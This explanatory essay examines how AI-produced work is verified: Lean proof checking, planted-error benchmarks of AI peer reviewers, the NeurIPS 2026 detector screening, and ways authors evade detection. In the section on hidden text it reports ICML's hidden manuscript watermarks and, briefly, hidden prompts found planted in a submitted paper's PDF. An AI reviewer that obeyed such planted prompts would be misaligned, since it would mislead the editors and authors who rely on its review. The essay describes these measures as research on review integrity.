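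In the formula for escaped errors, the catch rate for invalid steps is then as close to 100% as any review gets. Neither the number of bad steps in the first draft nor the identity of the author matters, because no bad steps should remain in the accepted proof. Lean applies the same procedure and acceptance standard to proofs from a famous professor, a student and a language model.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A referee reading one line a second, day and night, would have needed more than six months to finish it. But the Lean and Mathlib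 communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

Computer checking is just as strict when applied to human work. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced in October 2026 that its agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors. Mathematicians announced it as finished in the early 1980s, but then found a large gap that wasn't filled until 2004. Dozens of AI agents, directed by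 Axiom's staff, formalised the whole argument in 24 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's account, says that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Expert readers had left these errors uncorrected, and they were found because the AI-written version had to pass Lean's checks.

### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that however far you count, you will find another pair of primes that differ by two. If an author left out "however far you count", the formal statement would be only that some such pair exists. The numbers 3 and 5 prove that, and Lean would accept the proof.

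Definitions can mislead in less obvious ways. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it returns zero if the answer would be negative, so 2 − 5 = 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction can therefore mean something different from what a mathematician would expect. Someone has to check both the theorem's statement and each definition behind it.

Checking that a theorem is stated correctly in Lean takes far less work than checking its proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, has had a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis for years. In this version, the hypothesis is that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the real part of the input is one half, except at the known "trivial" zeros and at the point 1, where the function is not properly defined. A mathematician can compare that statement with a textbook and then check the definition of the zeta function.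 The classification of finite simple groups needs more care because its statement has to define every group on the list, including 26 exceptional ones.

Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting or help anyone understand why it is true, so journals will still need people to judge whether a result was worth proving. But those people no longer have to verify thousands of steps as well, which calls for a different kind of attention.

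Most expert work cannot be divided this way. A treatment guideline depends on what happened to patients, and a legal memo depends on how judges are likely to read a statute, so no one can write either as a formal statement that follows from agreed rules. Reviewers of prose therefore have to use a less certain check, and the main candidate is review by another AI.

### How many errors AI reviewers catch

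Litvak and several other groups have now given AI reviewers the kind of planted-error test that journals gave human reviewers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested the system that reviewed submissions to the AAAI-26 conference.

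| Test | Papers | Errors caught by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Artificial intelligence | 64% (only full system tested) |

These rates are more than twice as high as those of the *BMJ* reviewers, but they don't show that AI is twice as good at peer review, because none of these tests gave the same doctored papers to human reviewers. The *BMJ* errors were flaws in how researchers had designed and reported medical studies, while the newer tests also include wrong digits, altered equations and typos. Language models also wrote or helped to write many of the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the models found them too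 easily, and making harder ones required deleting text from the papers as well as changing it.

The share of errors caught depends heavily on the system. Three leading models given the same one-sentence request for a referee report caught 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Two small models designed or trained to review papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either astrophysics or machine learning, the field they were built for.

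Combining models helps more than rerunning one. When Litvak ran the same model three times, the extra runs found no new errors, but pooling the general-purpose models raised the total to 91. Nguyen and colleagues got 83% by pooling six models, 12 points more than the best single model. In Song's smaller study, pairing the original model with a strong outside one still missed 65 of 150 errors.

### False alarms and trivial complaints

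A reviewer could catch every error by objecting to every sentence, so a catch rate means little without a measure of false alarms. Litvak didn't include one. The best system made about 51 comments per paper. If an author spent two minutes on each, reviewing them would take an hour and 42 minutes, and only about seven would concern planted errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were valuable, though they may have been, since the original papers presumably had faults of their own.

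Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false alarms, by running each reviewer on copies without planted errors and having a panel of AI models and some software judge the complaints. For most systems, the panel judged fewer than 10% of the complaints to be clearly false. Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, raised 106 complaints about 15 astrophysics papers, and about three of them were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to judge the mathematical complaints, which may have favoured their system. A person verified the judgements about which planted errors were caught for only one paper, and no one verified the judgements about false alarms.

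Song attributed about 9% of the outside models' false alarms to gaps in the models' knowledge, and most of these were reports that a tool or feature did not exist. An AI reviewer without information about a new product may flag it as a fabrication, much as ICLR's software flagged real papers with translated titles.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the others.

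| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The AI's results in the last column are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviewers averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five points has a reason to leave out the trivial ones. A journal could try the same limit on its human reviewers.

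The study also found that three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers made, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the humans did. Among pairs of comments from two AI reviewers, 21% made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two humans. A journal that replaced one human on a panel with an AI would lose little variety, but one that replaced them all would get a narrower range of criticisms than the number of reviewers suggests.

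### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, gave one clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 meeting. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI system produced all of its reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

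Biswas and colleagues then received 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and organisers, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

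These are opinions from people who chose to answer. An author can be impressed by a long, confidently worded list of technical errors without checking whether each one is real, so the survey can't replace a measurement of accuracy. The most informative result may be that only 14% of the reviewers and organisers said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. If the AI was finding errors that mattered, most of the people deciding on the papers either already knew about them or did not let them affect their view.

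In the planted-error test of the same system, the AI reviewed each paper in stages. The stage that judged a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors in that category, but the final review mentioned only 45% of them. The AI dropped some of the errors it had already found when it condensed its notes, so an organisation that uses such a system should keep the notes as well as the summary.

### Making some of the checks compulsory

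AI reviewers are far less reliable at checking prose than Lean is at checking proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AI reviewers missed about three in ten of the planted errors in these tests, so errors can remain even when a reviewer reports none. But some parts of a document can be checked more strictly than the rest.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, on the astrophysics papers. With a one-sentence request, it caught 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran scripts to recalculate the papers' numbers, and caught 61% of all errors and 91% of the numerical ones. Scripts could also check a sum in a company report or a dose in a guideline. But they only test whether the numbers agree with each other, so they can't detect that someone measured the wrong thing.

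Telling reviewers to check citations was often less effective than making the search a required step. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which must retrieve each cited paper before judging the claim, caught 47%. The required step brought no advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered the literature. NeurIPS told its human reviewers to flag fabricated citations, and they missed about 100. ICLR and ACL had more success after they made the search a fixed step that did not depend on a reviewer remembering it.

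Omissions remain the hardest problem, and they were the only errors that escaped every system in Litvak's test. In Lean, a missing step makes the proof fail because the statement at the top of the file specifies what the proof must establish. A discharge summary or legal memo has no such statement, so a missing paragraph causes no such failure. The closest substitute is a list of required contents, but simply giving reviewers the list may achieve little. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were. A journal could instead require authors to enter the page where each required item appears before it sends a paper out for review, and a program could reject any form with a blank.

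## Can a separate standard for AI work be enforced?

ACL could run its reference check on every paper without knowing who had written it. A rule that applies only to AI drafts requires someone to identify those drafts first. Authors can disclose their use of AI, software can try to detect it in the text, and drafting records can show how someone produced the work. The position-paper track at NeurIPS used all three methods in 2026.

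### The NeurIPS position papers

Position papers argue for a view rather than report new results. The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track required submissions to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), the chairs argued that AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves verification to the reviewers.

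The chairs checked 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it puts the chance of AI-generated text there above 75%. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags, and 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%. A long window might be flagged when AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They based their decisions on the score and some further evidence:

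| Score | Further evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

In total, 178 papers (18.4%) were marked for rejection without review, normally with no appeal. For another 123 (12.7%), authors had until June 15 to show that they had followed the rule.

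The chairs had good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Audits had put its false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper among 969. The chairs also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, and all scored below 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same version of Pangram on 495 human-written passages and found no false positives either.

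Researchers disagree about how reliable AI detectors are. Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, and his co-authors (2026) concluded that current detectors are neither effective nor robust. But Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on their test texts. The journalist Tim Requarth corrected his article *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* in April 2026 after consulting independent computer scientists, and now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by AI. This evidence suggests that the NeurIPS scan was unlikely to flag a paper written without AI.

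Authors who wrote their own papers and then had AI edit them had more reason to worry about false alarms. The chairs tested this risk by having GPT-5.5 alter passages from ten old papers. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permissible ones, which ranged from proofreading to borderline cases such as heavy line editing and translation. But with only ten passages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so the test gives little support for rejecting 178 papers.

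The chairs enforced a rule about how authors write and did not measure whether the rejected papers contained more errors than the rest. They could therefore have rejected a careful paper drafted by AI while sending a careless one written by a person on to review.

### Written by AI or polished by AI

Other tests suggest that detectors often do flag human writing that AI has polished. David Crotty of The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, describes an investigation by *Nature*'s news team into Pangram and a rival, GPTZero. It found that both give similar "AI-generated" labels to text that AI wrote from scratch and to text that a person wrote and AI then translated or polished.

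In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) found the same weakness in their own detectors, which flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews written by people and polished by AI, even at a setting meant to flag only one human text in 20,000.

This matters because many rules allow AI polishing. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, surveyed past reviewers before setting its 2026 peer-review rules, and about 70% said they were likely to have AI polish their reviews. The conference allowed this for reviewers who chose its more permissive policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that allowing polishing ruled out certain detection tools, and that parts of the policy were "not realistically enforceable".

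A detector can rate people who broke the rules as less suspicious than people who followed them. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has AI correct the English. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot but writes every word of the review. Most conferences allow the first and forbid the second, but a detector could find traces of AI only in the first reviewer's text.

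They also calculate how many innocent authors a good detector would accuse. Suppose a conference gets 20,000 submissions and its detector catches 80% of the authors who break the rule.

| Authors who broke the rule | False positive rate | Rule-breakers flagged | Innocent authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 |
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 |
| 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 |

The second row assumes the same detector as the first, but more than half of the accused authors did nothing wrong. False accusations were probably a smaller share of all accusations at NeurIPS, where heavy AI use seems to have been common. A hospital or law firm where few people break the rule would be closer to the second row.

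### Avoiding detection

AI detectors work best on text that no one has tried to disguise. Epoch AI found that the detector Pangram caught all 297 passages that models had written from a simple prompt. When the models received five samples of a real author's work and instructions to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. Some writers now add typos on purpose so that readers will think a person wrote the text, according to the Reuters Institute.

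A detector's results can also change because AI models change. *MELD* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 47% of new preprints on artificial intelligence in January 2026 and 30% in June. The paper suggests that the models' writing style may have changed, though researchers might also have started using AI less. An organisation can't tell from the drop alone which explanation is right.

Human experts are not a reliable substitute for AI-detection software. Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, studied treatment plans for people distressed by flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Each plan lists feared situations for the patient to face, from easier to harder. Three specialists rated plans by GPT-5 and by expert clinicians without knowing that AI was involved, and gave them similar scores for safety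 and overall quality. The researchers then told the specialists that AI had written some of the plans, and asked each of them to pick out the AI plan in 18 pairs.

The three specialists correctly identified the AI plan in 17 of 54 comparisons, when guessing would have given about 27. One specialist got only one pair right, which accounts for most of the shortfall, and the AI plan always appeared at the top of the screen, which could have skewed the answers. None of the three did better than chance, but this isn't enough to show that clinicians generally mistake AI work for human work. In an earlier study by the same group, which used GPT-4 and plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder, clinicians identified the AI plan between 67% and 94% of the time. The tasks differed, so better models may explain only part of the change.

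### Catching reviewers with hidden text

ICML had more success by testing whether reviewers had given a manuscript to a chatbot, instead of judging their writing style. Some of its 2026 reviewers had agreed not to use AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how the conference put random watermarks in the manuscripts it sent out, so that a review written by a chatbot could reveal that it had been given the file. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. A person checked every case, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the agreement.

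This is far better evidence than a style score, since a reviewer working alone has almost no reason to reproduce a hidden mark. But the method works only when the organisation supplies the document, so it can't show whether an author used AI to write a submission. Hidden prompts can also confuse honest people. The Transmitter reports that a NeurIPS reviewer who converted his PDFs to Word files found hidden prompts in one, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put them there.

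AI companies can also put watermarks in their models' output, but checking for these requires a secret key from the company (Fortune, 2025). An organisation would therefore need the cooperation of every company whose model its authors might use.

### Why authors hide their use of AI

Disclosure avoids the errors of detectors, but it can disadvantage people who disclose. Fiedler and Döpke ran experiments with German theses in which evaluators judged identical texts under different labels. According to Hazra and colleagues, evaluators systematically favoured texts labelled as human-written, even when the labels were wrong. Without labels, both experts and non-experts struggled to tell AI writing from human writing and often rated the two as comparable. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that disclosing AI use also reduced trust in the person who disclosed it.

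In Hazra and colleagues' trial, reviewers saw no labels, and the source of an abstract made no difference to their decisions. The penalty in the labelling experiments therefore seems to come from the label, not from anything readers notice in the text.

Readers who can't check a document might reasonably trust it less if they learn that AI wrote it, so when two authors use AI in the same way and only one discloses it, only that author loses trust. Extra checks for disclosed AI work add to this disadvantage. They may also target the wrong drafts, because an author who fully discloses AI use may be more likely to have checked the work than one who conceals it.

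Some journals don't enforce their rules on disclosing AI use. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes getting three papers to review within two months that he believed were largely or substantially written by AI. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but the authors had disclosed none of it or only part. The editors told Munger they would take no action, though he could raise his concerns in a critical review. Munger was judging by style and could have been wrong about a paper, but the editors would have given the same answer if he was right.

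NeurIPS gave authors a better reason to be honest. It rejected a paper that scored 60% if its authors had denied using AI or declared nothing, but if they had declared AI use, the score alone was not enough for rejection. This incentive works only when authors expect to be caught, so disclosure again depends on detection.

Authors can also break a disclosure rule by accident. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that NeurIPS's main track doesn't require authors to disclose routine language editing by AI, while ICLR does. Someone who submits an AI-edited paper to one conference and then the other has to disclose the editing only at ICLR.

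### Records of how authors worked

NeurIPS wanted evidence on 123 papers. For each one, authors had to supply an online version history, or a good equivalent, and identify a draft from before they used AI, the draft just after AI's most substantive edits, and the final version. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that a person had verified the result.

Such a history is more informative than a score because it can show that the argument existed before the author used AI. But the chairs' published rule had not told authors to keep one, and someone who wrote in an ordinary file might have had nothing to send. A dishonest author could have a chatbot write rough notes, save them as the early draft, and then ask for a finished paper. The organisers also have to read each file of evidence, which takes more work than checking a score.

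Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest having reviewers use an approved AI tool that keeps a log. NeurIPS already limits reviewers to a tool it has approved, on papers where it allows them to use AI. The log can show what a reviewer asked that tool to do, but not what they asked a chatbot on their phone. Recording everything on reviewers' computers would reveal more of their AI use, but it would be an unreasonable invasion of privacy.

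### When AI and people both write

Some work would be hard to classify even with a complete record. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra describe in detail how they used AI for their paper on detectors. They proposed the research questions, though some ideas emerged from discussions with AI. They drafted most of the main text, had Claude polish it, and then revised it. They wrote some passages in Chinese and had Claude translate them. Claude also helped write the code, produced all the figures and tables, and wrote most of the first draft of the appendix. The researchers reviewed the results and took full responsibility for the paper.

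A rule could set a threshold for the share of a paper's words that AI wrote, but the result would depend on how that share is measured. Suppose a detector divides each paper into passages, flags those in which AI wrote at least half the words, and reports the percentage flagged. A paper in which AI wrote half of every passage would score 100%, while one in which AI wrote all of the second half and none of the first would score 50%, although both contain the same amount of AI text. Under its rules, NeurIPS would automatically reject the first paper but could send the second to review if its authors had declared their use of AI.

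Some detectors have a "mixed" category for text written partly by AI, but using it produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Counting "mixed" results as AI and accepting less confident results raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra trained detectors to recognise AI-polished text as a separate category. In a test on peer reviews, the detectors classified at most 3% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. On recent preprints, they labelled no more than 1.1% of passages as polished in any month and up to 31.1% as AI-generated. The researchers had expected more polishing, and suggest that people now commonly use AI for more than that. The public version of their tool puts polished text in the same category as human text.

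*MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate AI's edits word by word. That could give a more accurate count of the words AI changed, but little can be learned from it about whether anyone checked the work. A doctor might let AI write 95% of a discharge summary and compare every line with the patient's notes. Another might write the summary personally and let AI change one dose. Sending only the first summary for extra checks would miss the more dangerous one.

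Asking authors about their work gets closer to what a reviewer needs to know. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, chose ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *AI代写论文露馅* that he held meetings about seven of the papers. In three of those meetings, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. All ten papers were still rejected.

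Shah didn't need to know whether those authors had used AI. Someone who can't explain a paper can't take meaningful responsibility for it, whoever wrote it. An author who used AI heavily but understands the result can pass this test. The sample was small and Shah had picked papers that were already in trouble, so the conversations don't show how common it is for authors to be unable to explain their papers. Conversations also take time, and editors have less of it as submissions increase.

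### When drafts outnumber reviewers

Reviewing everything the same way means no one has to identify AI drafts, but it can fail if there are too many drafts. The NeurIPS position-paper track received 969 submissions in 2026, up from 657 the year before (NeurIPS, 2025). If the number of reviewers stays the same, each has almost 50% more papers to read.

Software maintainers face a similar shortage. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November 2026 that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Some of those may have been reported too recently to be fixed. Still, AI can find flaws much faster than maintainers can confirm and repair them.

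One response is to limit submissions. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes rules against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. ICML treats all of an author's submissions as prior work, so related ones must cite and discuss each other. If authors break this rule, the conference may reject all their papers. Authors must also nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the review process.

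None of these rules depends on who wrote the papers, and the reviewing duty brings in more reviewers as submissions grow. If each paper needs three reviews, there are enough reviews if every nominated reviewer takes three papers and nobody is nominated twice. The penalties are harsher, since a research group's leader could lose every paper because a student split one piece of work into too many papers. A cap on papers per author would be gentler, but it would turn away good work from productive groups, and people could get around it by dividing the authorship among themselves.

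Fees would instead make weak submissions unprofitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that an acceptance is worth $2,000 to an author and a weak paper has a 5% chance of being accepted, so submitting it is worth $100 on average. Nobody would spend $1,500 worth of time writing such a paper, but producing it with AI might cost only $20. A $100 fee would remove the profit, while a good paper with a 50% chance would still be worth submitting. But $100 is much harder for a student in a poor country to pay than for a large company. Refunding the fee for every paper that reviewers consider serious, even if they reject it, would reduce the unfairness, though the student would still have to pay upfront.

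Automatic screening puts the smallest burden on honest authors. A journal can search for every cited source, and a software project can require every bug report to include code that triggers the fault, whether a person or an AI found the bug. Authors can run the same checks before submitting and fix those errors without using reviewers' time. But screening won't reduce the number of papers for long, because AI can also fix whatever the software flags. An organisation that still has more drafts than its reviewers can read properly will also need to limit submissions or charge a fee.
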